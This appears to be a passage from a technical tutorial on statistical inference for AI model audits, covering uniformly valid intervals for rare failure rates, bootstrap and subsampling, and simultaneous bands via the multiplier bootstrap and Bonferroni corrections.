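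The Bayesian column shows 0% because, when there are no failures, the interval starts at 0.0025%, above the true rate of 0.001%. It starts there because it always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the updated distribution. The mistake is harmless if the auditor only needs an upper limit. Cutting off only the upper end when there are no failures also avoids it.

### Average coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these intervals by simulation. In each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies from a prior and generated 200 artificial test sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 test sets. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and checked 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%.

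In Bowyer and colleagues' simplest experiment, the questions were independent and the true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also had poor coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well even on very small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the exact interval, which they regard as too wide in practice. With clustered questions, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one that Miller recommends gave correct coverage on small test sets.

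The 92.5% is an average over true accuracies. With 100 questions, the normal interval's coverage is about 94% when the accuracy is 50% but only 63% when it is 1% or 99%. A uniform prior gives little weight to such extreme values, so they hardly affect the average. This weighting is reasonable for a benchmark on which models could plausibly get any score. An auditor who studies rare failures mostly cares about rates near zero, where the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are at their worst too. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a survey, similarly qualifies its summary of the work, describing the Bayesian intervals as having adequate coverage when one can specify an appropriate prior.

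No one seems to have published a direct reply to Bowyer and colleagues. The practice they criticise is common. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a post about Miller's paper, shows how to calculate the normal interval. Some newer software uses other intervals for proportions, such as the Wilson intervals in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026). The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They probably concede too much for rare behaviours, since at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the interval's coverage is still only 93% with 10,000 inputs.

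### Quantities with a kink

Auditors often report a quantity calculated from rates, such as the size of an effect or the higher of two error rates. The standard way to approximate the error in such a quantity is the *delta method*. If $t$ is an estimate of an unknown $d$ and the auditor wants $\phi(d)$, the delta method replaces $\phi$ near $d$ with a straight line of slope $\phi'(d)$. The error of $\phi(t)$ is then roughly $\phi'(d)$ times the error of $t$.

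Kasy asks when this approximation holds uniformly. The answer depends on how large the error of the straight line is compared with the change along the line:

$$\Delta(t,d)=\frac{|\phi(t)-\phi(d)-\phi'(d)(t-d)|}{|\phi'(d)|\,|t-d|}.$$

The pointwise result needs only that this ratio go to zero as $t$ approaches $d$, which it does if $\phi$ is differentiable at $d$ with a non-zero slope. For the uniform result, Kasy requires the ratio to stay below some function of the distance $|t-d|$ alone that goes to zero with the distance, so the same bound must apply at every $d$.

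The absolute value fails this condition. Suppose a new system prompt raises the refusal rate by $d=0.1$ points and the auditor estimates a fall of 0.1 points. The line gives an absolute value of $-0.1$, but the actual value is 0.1, and $\Delta=1$. If the rise and the estimated fall were both a hundred times smaller, $\Delta$ would still be 1.

Reporting an effect's size without its sign keeps two-sided intervals valid but can make one-sided claims wrong too often. Suppose the estimated effect $T$ is normally distributed around the true effect $d$ with standard error $s$, and $d$ is close to zero. The two-sided interval $|T|\pm1.96s$ still contains $|d|$ at least 95% of the time, because $|T|$ is never further from $|d|$ than $T$ is from $d$. But the one-sided claim "the effect is at least $|T|-1.645s$", which should be wrong 5% of the time, is wrong 10% of the time when $d=0$. The reported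 size $|T|$ is also biased upward. If the true effect is zero and the standard error is 2 points, the average reported size is 1.6 points.

The same problem arises with the larger of two rates, since

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{|a-b|}{2},$$

which has a kink where the rates are equal. If two groups have the same error rate and the auditor estimates each with the same standard error, the higher estimate minus 1.645 standard errors exceeds the true rate about 10% of the time. For fixed, unequal rates this excess disappears as $m$ grows. For rates that differ by much less than a standard error it is always there.

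Kasy's less obvious example is $\phi(d)=d^2$, which is smooth everywhere. Near zero the slope $2d$ is so small that the error of the linear approximation dominates. Suppose the auditor reports $T^2\pm1.96\cdot2|T|s$ as a nominal 95% interval for a squared effect. When the true effect is about 1.5 standard errors, even this two-sided interval contains the true squared effect only about 86% of the time, at any sample size.

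Kasy proves that such problems cannot occur if $d$ lies in a closed and bounded range on which $\phi$ is smooth and its slope is never zero. For the absolute value, this means ruling out effects near zero in advance, but the auditor usually wants to find out whether there is an effect.

Valid intervals can still exist when the delta method fails. If a uniformly valid interval for the effect runs from $-1$ to 3 points, the auditor can report that the effect's absolute value is between 0 and 3 points, which is correct whenever the original interval is. For the larger of two rates $a$ and $b$, the auditor can use the larger of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper limits, provided the two intervals have a simultaneous guarantee. More generally, Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that uniformly valid intervals can exist for quantities whose usual estimators behave irregularly.

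### When resampling works uniformly

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, but it does not necessarily avoid these problems. The auditor draws $m$ inputs from the test set with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. In *subsampling*, the auditor instead draws smaller sets of $b$ inputs without replacement, where $b$ grows with $m$ but $b/m$ goes to zero.

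Neither method solves the rare-behaviour problem. If the test set contains no failures, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap interval is again the single point 0. In *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, Romano and Shaikh (2012) use the symmetric case, a success rate very near 1, to show that the worst coverage of the bootstrap can tend to zero.

Their general conditions concern a scaled error such as $R_m=\sqrt m(\bar Y-\mu)$. Let $J_m(x,P)$ be the probability that $R_m\le x$ when the data come from $P$. Subsampling uses the variation in samples of size $b$ to predict the variation in samples of size $m$, so it works uniformly if

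$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sup_x\ |J_b(x,P)-J_m(x,P)|\to0.$$

Romano and Shaikh also prove a converse. If this gap stays away from zero, coverage falls below the nominal level for some choice of error levels.

The bootstrap uses the observed distribution $\hat P_m$ in place of $P$ and keeps the sample size at $m$. It works uniformly if the observed distribution gets close to the true one along every sequence $P_m$ in the class, and if any two sequences of distributions that get close to each other give nearly the same $J_m$. What counts as close depends on the problem. In the rare-behaviour case, a true rate of $1/m$ and an observed rate of 0 are close as numbers, but the scaled error varies under the first and is always zero under the second.

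For a mean, Romano and Shaikh reduce this to one condition on the class. Write $Z=(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ for the score in units of its standard deviation. Both methods are uniformly valid for the studentised mean (the error divided by its estimated standard error) if

$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P\!\left[Z^2\,\mathbf 1\{|Z|>\lambda\}\right]=0.$$

The expectation measures how much of the variance comes from scores more than $\lambda$ standard deviations from the mean. The condition rules out classes in which a few extreme scores can account for a large share of the variance, no matter how large $\lambda$ is.

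When scores are 0 or 1 and the failure rate is 1/1,000, a single failure is about 32 standard deviations above the mean, and failures account for 99.9% of the variance. Both figures rise as the rate approaches zero, so the condition fails over the full range of rates between 0 and 1. It holds if the auditor can assume that the rate lies between, say, 5% and 95%. According to Derumigny and colleagues, who cite earlier work, the same condition also determines whether the ordinary normal interval is uniformly exact. So for a single rate, replacing the normal interval with a bootstrap interval does not widen the class of distributions for which an auditor can rely on the result.

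Resampling can also be valid for one limit of an interval and fail for the other. Suppose the auditor knows that a new filter cannot make a model worse, so the improvement is at least zero, and reports any negative estimate as zero. Romano and Shaikh show that subsampling then gives uniformly valid lower limits for the improvement but not upper limits. If the true improvement is a small multiple of $1/\sqrt m$, an upper limit that should be correct 95% of the time is correct only about half the time. Estimates from the small subsamples vary as they would if the improvement were zero, but the full sample is large enough for the difference to matter.

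### Scores without an upper limit

Some audits measure quantities with no natural maximum, such as the money an AI agent loses on a task. Even the exact interval has no counterpart for these quantities, because Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that if the class of distributions is rich enough, no interval for the mean can be both informative and valid for every distribution in the class.

A very rare, very large score can change the mean without appearing in the data. Suppose an agent loses \$1 on almost every task, but with probability one in a million it loses \$10 billion. Its mean loss is about \$10,001 per task. In an audit of 1,000 tasks, there is a 99.9% chance that every observed loss is \$1, just as it would be if the large loss were impossible. A confidence interval for the mean that is valid in both cases must nearly always include \$10,001 after 1,000 losses of \$1. The same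 argument works for a loss of any size, so the interval cannot have an upper limit.

This argument does not apply to scores between 0 and 1, because an event with probability $\varepsilon$ can change their mean by at most $\varepsilon$. If the event has at least a 5% chance of not appearing among $m$ inputs, then $\varepsilon$ is at most about $3/m$, so with 1,000 inputs the event can change the mean by at most about 0.003. Bounded scores therefore make a uniformly valid interval possible, but the normal interval is not uniformly valid, as the rare-behaviour example shows.

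For losses or other unbounded scores, the auditor has to add an assumption or change the target. One option is to cap each loss at a fixed amount and report the mean of the capped losses. This mean is a valid target, but it excludes the part of the risk above the cap.

### What uniform validity costs

A guarantee that covers the worst distribution is usually too cautious for the others, but the extra interval width can be very small. With 500 failures in 1,000 runs, the exact interval is less than 2% wider than the normal-approximation interval.

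The interval is wider if the method uses less information about the scores. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval, valid at every $m$, for the mean of any scores between 0 and 1, including partial grades such as 0.3. For 95% coverage its half-width is $1.36/\sqrt m$, which is 4.3 points for 1,000 inputs regardless of the scores. After one failure in 1,000 runs, the Hoeffding upper limit is 4.4%, compared with 0.56% for the exact binomial interval.

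Tests can also become more conservative. In *Testing Sign Agreement*, Kim (2026) considers the hypothesis that several effects all have the same sign. An auditor could use such a test to check whether retraining raised refusals in one group of inputs and lowered them in another. For two groups with independent estimates, one of Kim's test statistics is large only if one estimate is clearly positive and the other clearly negative. When the signs differ, the statistic equals the smaller of the two estimates' absolute values, each measured in standard errors.

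If both true effects are zero, a cut-off of 1.00 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. If one effect is zero and the other is large, the same cut-off gives 16%, because only one estimate has to have the wrong sign by chance. The auditor does not know which case applies, so Kim uses the highest cut-off needed in any case the hypothesis allows, which here is 1.645. This lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5% when both effects are zero, but it also means some real disagreements will go undetected. Kim also develops a two-step test that first uses the data to rule out implausible effects. This test can recover some power, but it does not always do better.

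### Validity at every sample size

Uniform validity as defined above is still asymptotic. It guarantees that some $m_0(\varepsilon)$ works for the whole class but does not give its value. A *finite-sample* guarantee is stronger because it requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution in the class and every $m$. The exact binomial and Hoeffding intervals both meet this requirement. Finite-sample validity implies uniform validity, which implies that the limiting coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for each distribution in the class.

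Finite-sample intervals are often wider than they need to be, even with a lot of data. Derumigny and colleagues therefore look for intervals that are valid at every sample size and whose coverage tends to exactly $1-\alpha$, uniformly over the class. They prove that no such interval exists for 0-or-1 scores whose rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

For a fixed $m$, if the true rate is low enough, the auditor almost certainly sees no failures and gets the interval that the method returns for no failures. Coverage is then close to 100% if that interval contains the true rate and close to 0% if it does not, so it cannot be close to 95%. For a rare yes-or-no behaviour, the auditor therefore has to choose between an interval that covers too often, such as the exact one, and one that sometimes covers too rarely, such as Wilson's.

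Derumigny and colleagues do construct intervals with both properties for a different class, in which the *kurtosis* is at most some known number $K$. Kurtosis is the average of $Z^4$ and is high when a few extreme scores account for much of the variance. The idea is to use a theorem that bounds the error of the normal approximation at each sample size and to widen the interval by just enough to compensate. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is known, the interval is

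$$\bar Y\pm\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,z\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}+\delta_m\right),\qquad \delta_m=\frac{0.469\,K^{3/4}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $z(u)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $u$. As $m$ grows, $\delta_m$ goes to zero and the interval turns into the ordinary one. If $\delta_m$ is $\alpha/2$ or more, the method returns the whole real line. They also give a version for an unknown $\sigma$, with a further correction, and a second bound that is sharper in large samples.

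For $K=9$, the formula above gives no information below about 9,500 inputs. The interval is about 65% wider than the normal one at 10,000 inputs, about 8% wider at 100,000, and about 2% wider at a million. The sharper bound would improve these figures, but most audits have fewer inputs than these.

The method also needs a value for $K$. For 0-or-1 scores with rate $\mu$, the kurtosis is $1/(\mu(1-\mu))-3$, so assuming $K=9$ means assuming that the rate is between about 9% and 91%. To allow for a rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need $K=998$, and the simple formula would then require about 11 million inputs to give any limit. The exact binomial interval gives a useful limit with 1,000 inputs. The method is more useful for scores with many possible values and no known maximum, where neither the exact binomial interval nor Hoeffding's inequality applies.

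## The largest deviation as a test statistic

The intervals in the previous section each cover one rate, but most audits report many. Suppose an auditor tests 50 hypotheses at the 5% level and all 50 are true. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx0.92.$$

On average there will be 2.5 false alarms, and the auditor cannot distinguish them from real effects using the results alone. To avoid this, the auditor can find a cut-off that the largest of the 50 deviations would exceed only 5% of the time by chance alone, and report only deviations above it. This limits the probability of any false alarm to 5%. The same cut-off gives 50 intervals that all contain their true values simultaneously with 95% probability. The cut-off depends on the number of statements and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

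### All the deviations as one random function

Let $X_i$ be everything the auditor records on input $i$, and let $f$ be a function that turns this record into a number. For example, $f(X_i)$ could be the share of samples that are refusals, or it could be 1 if a toxicity score is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The average of $f$ over $m$ inputs differs from its expected value, and the scaled deviation is

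$$G_m(f)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(f(X_i)-\mathbb E f(X)\big).$$

The *empirical process* is the collection of these deviations for every $f$ in an index set $\mathcal F$. Statisticians treat it as a single random function, which takes $f$ as its argument and returns the deviation for $f$. A supremum statistic is the largest absolute value of this function,

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|G_m(f)|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{|G_m(f)|}{\hat\sigma(f)},$$

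where $\hat\sigma(f)$ is the estimated standard deviation of $f(X)$. The second version measures every deviation in standard errors.

For one fixed $f$ with finite variance, the ordinary central limit theorem makes $G_m(f)$ approximately normal. The *functional central limit theorem* makes the same claim about the whole random function. As $m$ grows, its distribution approaches that of a Gaussian process with the same covariances,

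$$\mathrm{Cov}(G(f),G(g))=\mathbb E[f(X)g(X)]-\mathbb E f(X)\,\mathbb E g(X).$$

An index set for which this holds is called a *Donsker class*. Any finite set of functions with finite variance is a Donsker class. An infinite set qualifies, roughly, if functions that nearly always agree also have nearly equal deviations, across the whole set at once. A finite grid of functions can then approximate the rest. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) gives two standard examples. One is the set of all statements of the form "the score is at most $t$", and the other is any bounded Vapnik–Chervonenkis class, which is a collection too simple to pick out every subset of a large set of points.

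### Every threshold at once

Thresholds are the best-known case. Suppose each input gets a toxicity score, and the auditor wants the share of inputs with a score of at most $t$, for every $t$. Let $F(t)$ be the true share in the population and $\hat F(t)$ the observed share. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap between these two curves in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990:

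$$\Pr\Big\{\sup_t|\hat F(t)-F(t)|>\varepsilon\Big\}\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a band with half-width

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

For 95% coverage and 1,000 inputs, the band's half-width is 4.3 percentage points. If 6% of the inputs in the test score above 0.8, the auditor can conclude that at most 10.3% of the population does. That conclusion stands even if the auditor chose 0.8 after looking at the data, because the band covers every threshold at once. The guarantee requires independent inputs, but it holds for every $m$ and every distribution of scores.

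The band's half-width of 4.3 points equals that of the Hoeffding interval for a single mean. A normal interval for one threshold has a half-width of 3.1 points when the share is 50%, so covering all the thresholds makes the interval about 40% wider there. The difference is much larger in the tails. When the share is 1%, the normal half-width is about 0.6 points but the band's is still 4.3, because the band does not scale deviations by their standard errors. The band covers the distribution of the scores that the auditor observes. If those scores are observed frequencies $\hat p_i$, their distribution differs from that of the true rates $p_i$.

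### What the maximum detects

An auditor can combine many results by taking the largest deviation, averaging them, or adding up their squares. The best choice depends on how many effects there are and on their signs.

Take 1,000 independent z-scores, each an estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there are no real effects, all of them are standard normal. A 5% test based on the largest absolute z-score needs a cut-off of 4.05. The sum of squares then follows a chi-squared distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom, so its cut-off is about 1,075. The mean of the scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, and the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors applies. The power of each test, calculated from these distributions, is:

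| Real effects | Maximum | Sum of squares | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score shifts by 5 | 84% | 14% | 5% |
| All scores shift up by 0.5 | 18% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| Half shift up by 0.5, half down by 0.5 | 18% | over 99% | 5% |

One shift of 5 adds 25 to the expected sum of squares, but that sum has a standard deviation of about 45 from chance alone. The same shift moves the mean by 0.16 standard errors, too little to detect in practice. Many small shifts are harder to detect from the largest deviation, because no single score stands out. Together, though, they add 250 to the expected sum of squares, and if they all have the same sign, they move the mean by about 16 standard errors.

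The third row resembles the earlier retraining example, where refusals rose on half the inputs and fell on the other half. The mean has no power beyond its 5% false-positive rate, while the sum of squares does not depend on the signs of the deviations.

The maximum also identifies which statements failed, whereas a large sum of squares indicates only that there are effects somewhere. So the maximum suits an auditor who worries about a severe failure in a few places, while the sum of squares suits one who suspects small changes everywhere. An auditor who worries about both can run each test at the 2.5% level, but should decide to do so before seeing the results.

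### Bonferroni and correlated errors

The simplest cut-off for the maximum comes from Bonferroni's inequality, which bounds the probability of at least one error by the sum of the individual error probabilities. With 50 statements, the auditor tests each at the $5\%/50=0.1\%$ level, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.29 standard errors. The cut-off grows slowly with the number of statements, reaching 4.06 for 1,000 and 5.45 for a million.

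Bonferroni's cut-off is valid for normal errors however they depend on one another. It is also nearly exact for independent errors, where the correct value is 3.28. If the errors are correlated, the 50 deviations tend to be large or small together, and their maximum is smaller. For normal errors that all have the same correlation with each other, numerical integration gives:

| Correlation between errors | Correct cut-off for 50 statements |
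|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | about 3.1 |
| 0.9 | about 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.96 |

When an auditor compares 50 system prompts with one baseline prompt on a fixed set of inputs, all 50 differences share the baseline's error. If every prompt's estimate has the same variance, the baseline contributes half the variance of each difference, so any two differences have a correlation of 0.5. Bonferroni intervals are then only about 5% too wide. At a correlation of 0.9 they are about 27% too wide, and the auditor would need about 60% more inputs to make them as narrow as intervals that account for the correlation.

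Sometimes the gain is much larger. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums of high-dimensional random vectors* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) compares the two cut-offs in a regression with many explanatory variables. The cut-off that allows for correlation is never larger than the Bonferroni cut-off. For some sets of variables, it stays bounded as the number of variables $L$ grows, while the Bonferroni cut-off grows like $\sqrt{\log L}$.

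### The multiplier bootstrap

In practice the auditor does not know the correlations. The multiplier bootstrap estimates the cut-off from the audit's own data without running the model again. In the system-prompt example, let $L=50$ be the number of prompts that the auditor compares with the baseline. The steps are:

1. For each input $i$ and prompt $\ell$, average the behaviour scores over the $n$ samples, and subtract the baseline's average on the same input. Call the result $D_{i\ell}$.
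2. Average $D_{i\ell}$ over the $m$ inputs to get the estimated effect $\hat\theta_\ell$. Centre the data by setting $x_{i\ell}=D_{i\ell}-\hat\theta_\ell$, and let $\hat\sigma_\ell$ be the standard deviation of $x_{1\ell},\dots,x_{m\ell}$.
3. Draw one random multiplier $\xi_i$ per input from a standard normal distribution, and calculate
$$T^*=\max_{1\le\ell\le L}\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,\hat\sigma_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^m\xi_i\,x_{i\ell}\right|.$$
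4. Repeat step 3 with fresh multipliers, say 10,000 times, and let $c$ be the value that 95% of the results stay below.
5. Report $\hat\theta_\ell\pm c\,\hat\sigma_\ell/\sqrt m$ for every prompt.

If the inputs come in clusters of related prompts, all inputs in a cluster get the same multiplier, and $\hat\sigma_\ell$ must also account for the clustering.

The method works because, once the data are fixed, the sums in step 3 are weighted sums of normal variables. They are therefore jointly normal, and the covariance between the unscaled sums for prompts $k$ and $\ell$ is

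$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_{ik}x_{i\ell},$$

which is exactly the sample covariance of the data. The simulated deviations are correlated in the same way as the real ones appear to be. The auditor never has to compute or invert the covariance matrix, which matters when $L$ is in the thousands.

Each input must keep the same multiplier for all 50 prompts. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) warn in *Low Rank for Rank*, a paper on ranking language models, that separate multipliers for each statement would remove the correlations and generally invalidate the calibration. The mistake is fairly harmless for two-sided intervals, which would be too wide rather than too narrow, because by Šidák's inequality independent normal errors with given variances have the largest maximum. But the auditor would lose the whole advantage over Bonferroni.

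The more serious mistake is to give each of the $mn$ samples its own multiplier without centring within inputs, which repeats the pooling error from the first section. One multiplier per input is right for the population target. For the fixed-set target, the auditor can subtract each input's average from its samples, multiply the remainders by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, and give each sample its own multiplier. The simulated deviations then reflect only the randomness of the outputs. This needs at least two samples per input, since with one sample every remainder is zero. The baseline's samples keep the same multipliers in all 50 comparisons.

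Centring also matters. Suppose the auditor wants a band for several behaviours rather than for differences, and one behaviour has a rate of 90%. With one output per input, that behaviour's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, but without centring the multiplier sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$, which is over three times too large.

The ordinary bootstrap has a similar problem. To test whether all effects are zero, an auditor might calculate the largest estimated effect in each resample and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cut-off. But the resampled effects vary around the observed ones, so the cut-off is nearly always above the observed maximum and the test almost never rejects. Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works if the auditor subtracts the observed effects from the resampled ones before taking the maximum. They also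 show that resampling from data altered to satisfy the hypothesis gives the same power in large samples.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also apply the method to *step-down* tests, which can find more effects at the same error rate. After rejecting every hypothesis whose deviation exceeds the cut-off, the auditor recalculates the cut-off using only the remaining hypotheses. The new cut-off is lower because it is based on a maximum over fewer hypotheses, so more deviations may exceed it. The auditor repeats this until no remaining deviation exceeds the cut-off.

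### More statements than inputs

The multiplier bootstrap uses normal variables to approximate the distribution of averages that are not exactly normal. For a fixed number of statements $L$, the ordinary central limit theorem justifies this as $m$ grows. But an audit with 1,000 inputs could easily involve 10,000 statements, and a theorem that holds $L$ fixed is little help in that case.

Chernozhukov and colleagues showed that the approximation can still work. Their theorem compares the maximum of $L$ scaled averages with the maximum of $L$ normal variables that have the same covariances. If the scores are bounded and no variance is too close to zero, the two distributions approach each other when $(\log L)^7/m$ goes to zero at a polynomial rate. The number of statements can therefore grow much faster than the number of inputs. The theorem requires neither a condition on the correlations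 nor a limiting distribution for the maximum, so it also covers cases where the Donsker condition fails.

The proof has three main steps. The maximum has kinks, so the first step replaces it with the smooth function

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{\ell=1}^L e^{\beta z_\ell},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log L)/\beta$. The second step gradually swaps the real data for normal data with the same means and covariances. Because these match, the change in the expected value of any smooth function of the maximum comes only from smaller, higher-order terms. The last step is an *anti-concentration* bound, which limits the probability that a normal maximum falls within a small distance of any given cut-off. A small error in the maximum can then have only a small effect on the probability of exceeding the cut-off. This step needs the lower limit on the variances.

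The error in this theorem shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/8}$. Apart from logarithms, halving it would take 256 times as many inputs. For a long time it was unclear how much better the rate could be. Lopes and Masini (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation*, recount conjectures that $m^{-1/6}$ or $m^{-1/4}$ might be the best possible without restrictions on the correlations. They prove that the rate is close to $m^{-1/2}$, so that halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. If the scores have unit variance and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a scale of at most $B$, the error is at most

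$$\frac{C\,B\,\log^3(Lm)\,\log m}{\sqrt m}$$

for some constant $C$. The bound depends on the distribution only through $B$, so it is uniform over all distributions that satisfy the condition. They prove a similar bound for the multiplier bootstrap, under a slightly stronger tail condition that also applies to sums and differences of pairs of scores.

Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Optimal central limit theorem for bounded random variables in high dimensions*, get smaller logarithms with a stronger assumption. For scores with unit variance that never exceed $B$ in absolute value, their bound is

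$$\frac{C\,B\,\log^{3/2}(eL)}{b^2\sqrt m},$$

where $b^2$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For fixed $B$ and $b$, the error vanishes if $(\log L)^3/m$ goes to zero, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence on $L$ and $m$ cannot be improved in general. With 10,000 statements and 1,000 inputs, $(\log L)^3$ is about 780, while $(\log L)^7$ is over 5 million.

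The eigenvalue assumption rules out statements that are exact combinations of others. An auditor violates it by reporting the differences between models A and B, B and C, and A and C, because the first two add up to the third. Lopes and Masini's result covers this case.

An auditor cannot use any of these bounds to work out how accurate a particular band is, because the constants are unspecified and the logarithms are large. With 50 statements and 1,000 inputs, the factor that multiplies $CB$ in Lopes and Masini's bound is about 277, although an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The factor falls below 1 only at around 700 billion inputs. Aronow and Lopatto's factor is more encouraging, at about 0.34 before dividing by $b^2$, but their bound still depends on $C$. The theorems mainly establish that the method does not break down as the number of statements grows.

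Simulations are more useful for judging accuracy at realistic sizes. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compared two simultaneous bands for the accuracy of forecasts, one using a bootstrap of the maximum and the other using Bonferroni. When the observations were independent, both had coverage very close to the stated level, even with many forecasts in the band. This is reassuring, though forecast errors are usually less extreme than the 0-or-1 scores of a rare behaviour.

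### Rare behaviours and small groups

A maximum over many statements is sensitive to the worst of them. Suppose an auditor measures ten independent behaviours on 1,000 inputs, and each has a true rate of 1 in 1,000. As in the previous section, each interval shrinks to the point 0 about 37% of the time, and a larger cut-off does not prevent this. The probability that all ten intervals contain their true rates is about $0.63^{10}$, or 1%. The multiplier bootstrap does not help, because every centred score is zero for a behaviour that never occurs in the sample.

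The theorems reflect this through $B$. After scaling to unit variance, a 0-or-1 score with a low rate $\mu$ can be as large as about $1/\sqrt\mu$, so $B\approx32$ for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Substituting this into Aronow and Lopatto's bound leaves a factor of

$$\frac{\log^{3/2}(eL)}{\sqrt{m\mu}},$$

again before dividing by $b^2$. The accuracy depends on $m\mu$, the expected number of occurrences, rather than on $m$. With 50 statements, the rarest behaviour would need about 120 expected occurrences before this factor even falls below 1. Since the constant is unknown, 120 is not a rule for practice, but a handful of occurrences is clearly too few.

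For rare 0-or-1 behaviours, combining Bonferroni with the exact binomial interval is safer. With 50 behaviours, each interval has 99.9% coverage. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 runs, its interval extends from 0 to 0.76%, compared with 0.37% for a single 95% interval. The simultaneous guarantee roughly doubles the upper limit, but it holds at every $m$ and for every set of rates.

Another option is to use the raw deviations, without dividing them by their standard errors. A statement with a tiny variance then has a tiny deviation and hardly affects the maximum. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that their variance condition becomes unnecessary if a fixed fraction of the statements have variances well above zero and are not too strongly correlated. *A scale-free density bound for Gaussian maxima* (2026) derives normal and bootstrap approximations for maxima in which some variances may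 be degenerate. The drawback, as with the band for thresholds, is that every interval gets the same width, which is far too wide for the rare behaviours.

Small groups cause a similar problem even if the behaviour is common. Suppose each of 50 separate groups has five inputs. Even if the scores were exactly normal, each group's deviation divided by its estimated standard error would follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It would exceed 3.29 about 3% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 78%. The multiplier bootstrap does not account for this because it keeps $\hat\sigma_\ell$ fixed in every draw. An auditor can rescale the deviations so that small groups do not dominate the maximum, but this widens the intervals for those groups.

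### Related inputs

Adversarial test sets often contain many versions of one request, and a model's results on those versions tend to be similar. Suppose 1,000 inputs consist of 100 clusters of ten, and the correlation between two inputs in the same cluster is 0.2. The true standard error is larger than the one for independent inputs by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(10-1)\times0.2}\approx1.67.$$

An auditor who uses the correct threshold of 3.29 for 50 statements but ignores the clusters is effectively using $3.29/1.67$, or about 1.97. If the 50 estimates are independent of each other, the probability of at least one false alarm is 92%, the same as with no correction for the number of statements, so a moderate correlation between inputs is enough to cancel that correction entirely.

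Using one multiplier per cluster fixes this if the auditor knows the clusters and has enough of them. The number of clusters then replaces $m$ in the theorems above. If the correlation within clusters is high, an audit with 1,000 inputs in eight clusters therefore has hardly more information than one with eight inputs.

The clusters are not always labelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of the text) and fits a Bayesian model that allows for dependence within the groups. On adversarial robustness benchmarks, this reduced the mean absolute error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. The paper does not use multipliers, but an auditor could assign them to these groups. The intervals would then depend on whether similar text corresponds to similar model behaviour, and two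 prompts with different wording can still exploit the same weakness.

Time series have a related problem, since consecutive observations resemble each other without forming separate clusters. Pohle and colleagues resample blocks of consecutive observations to preserve this dependence. When they compare two models' forecasts for the US economy in one example, allowing for dependence over time roughly doubles the width of the ordinary intervals, and the simultaneous bands are considerably wider than that. In simulations with strong dependence, the bootstrap band for the maximum covered the true values too rarely when it included many forecasts, because the estimated variances were too small. They therefore recommend Bonferroni for time series, since its extra width partly makes up for the underestimated variances. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who suspects dependence between inputs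 but cannot identify the clusters. However, as the example with 50 statements shows, a little extra width cannot make up for a standard error that is far too small.

### Index sets that are too rich

The bounds depend on the number of statements only through its logarithm, so an auditor can add statements almost without limit to a long list of averages. The same is not true of every collection.

The collection of all possible sets of inputs is an extreme example. Suppose the population is so varied that no prompt ever occurs twice. For any test set of 1,000 prompts, the collection includes the set of exactly those prompts. Its observed share is 100% and its true share is 0%, so the largest deviation is always 1, however many inputs the auditor collects. The collection is not a Donsker class, and its largest deviation provides no information about the model. A search over arbitrary groups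 of inputs has the same defect, because it can always find a group that contains only the observed failures.

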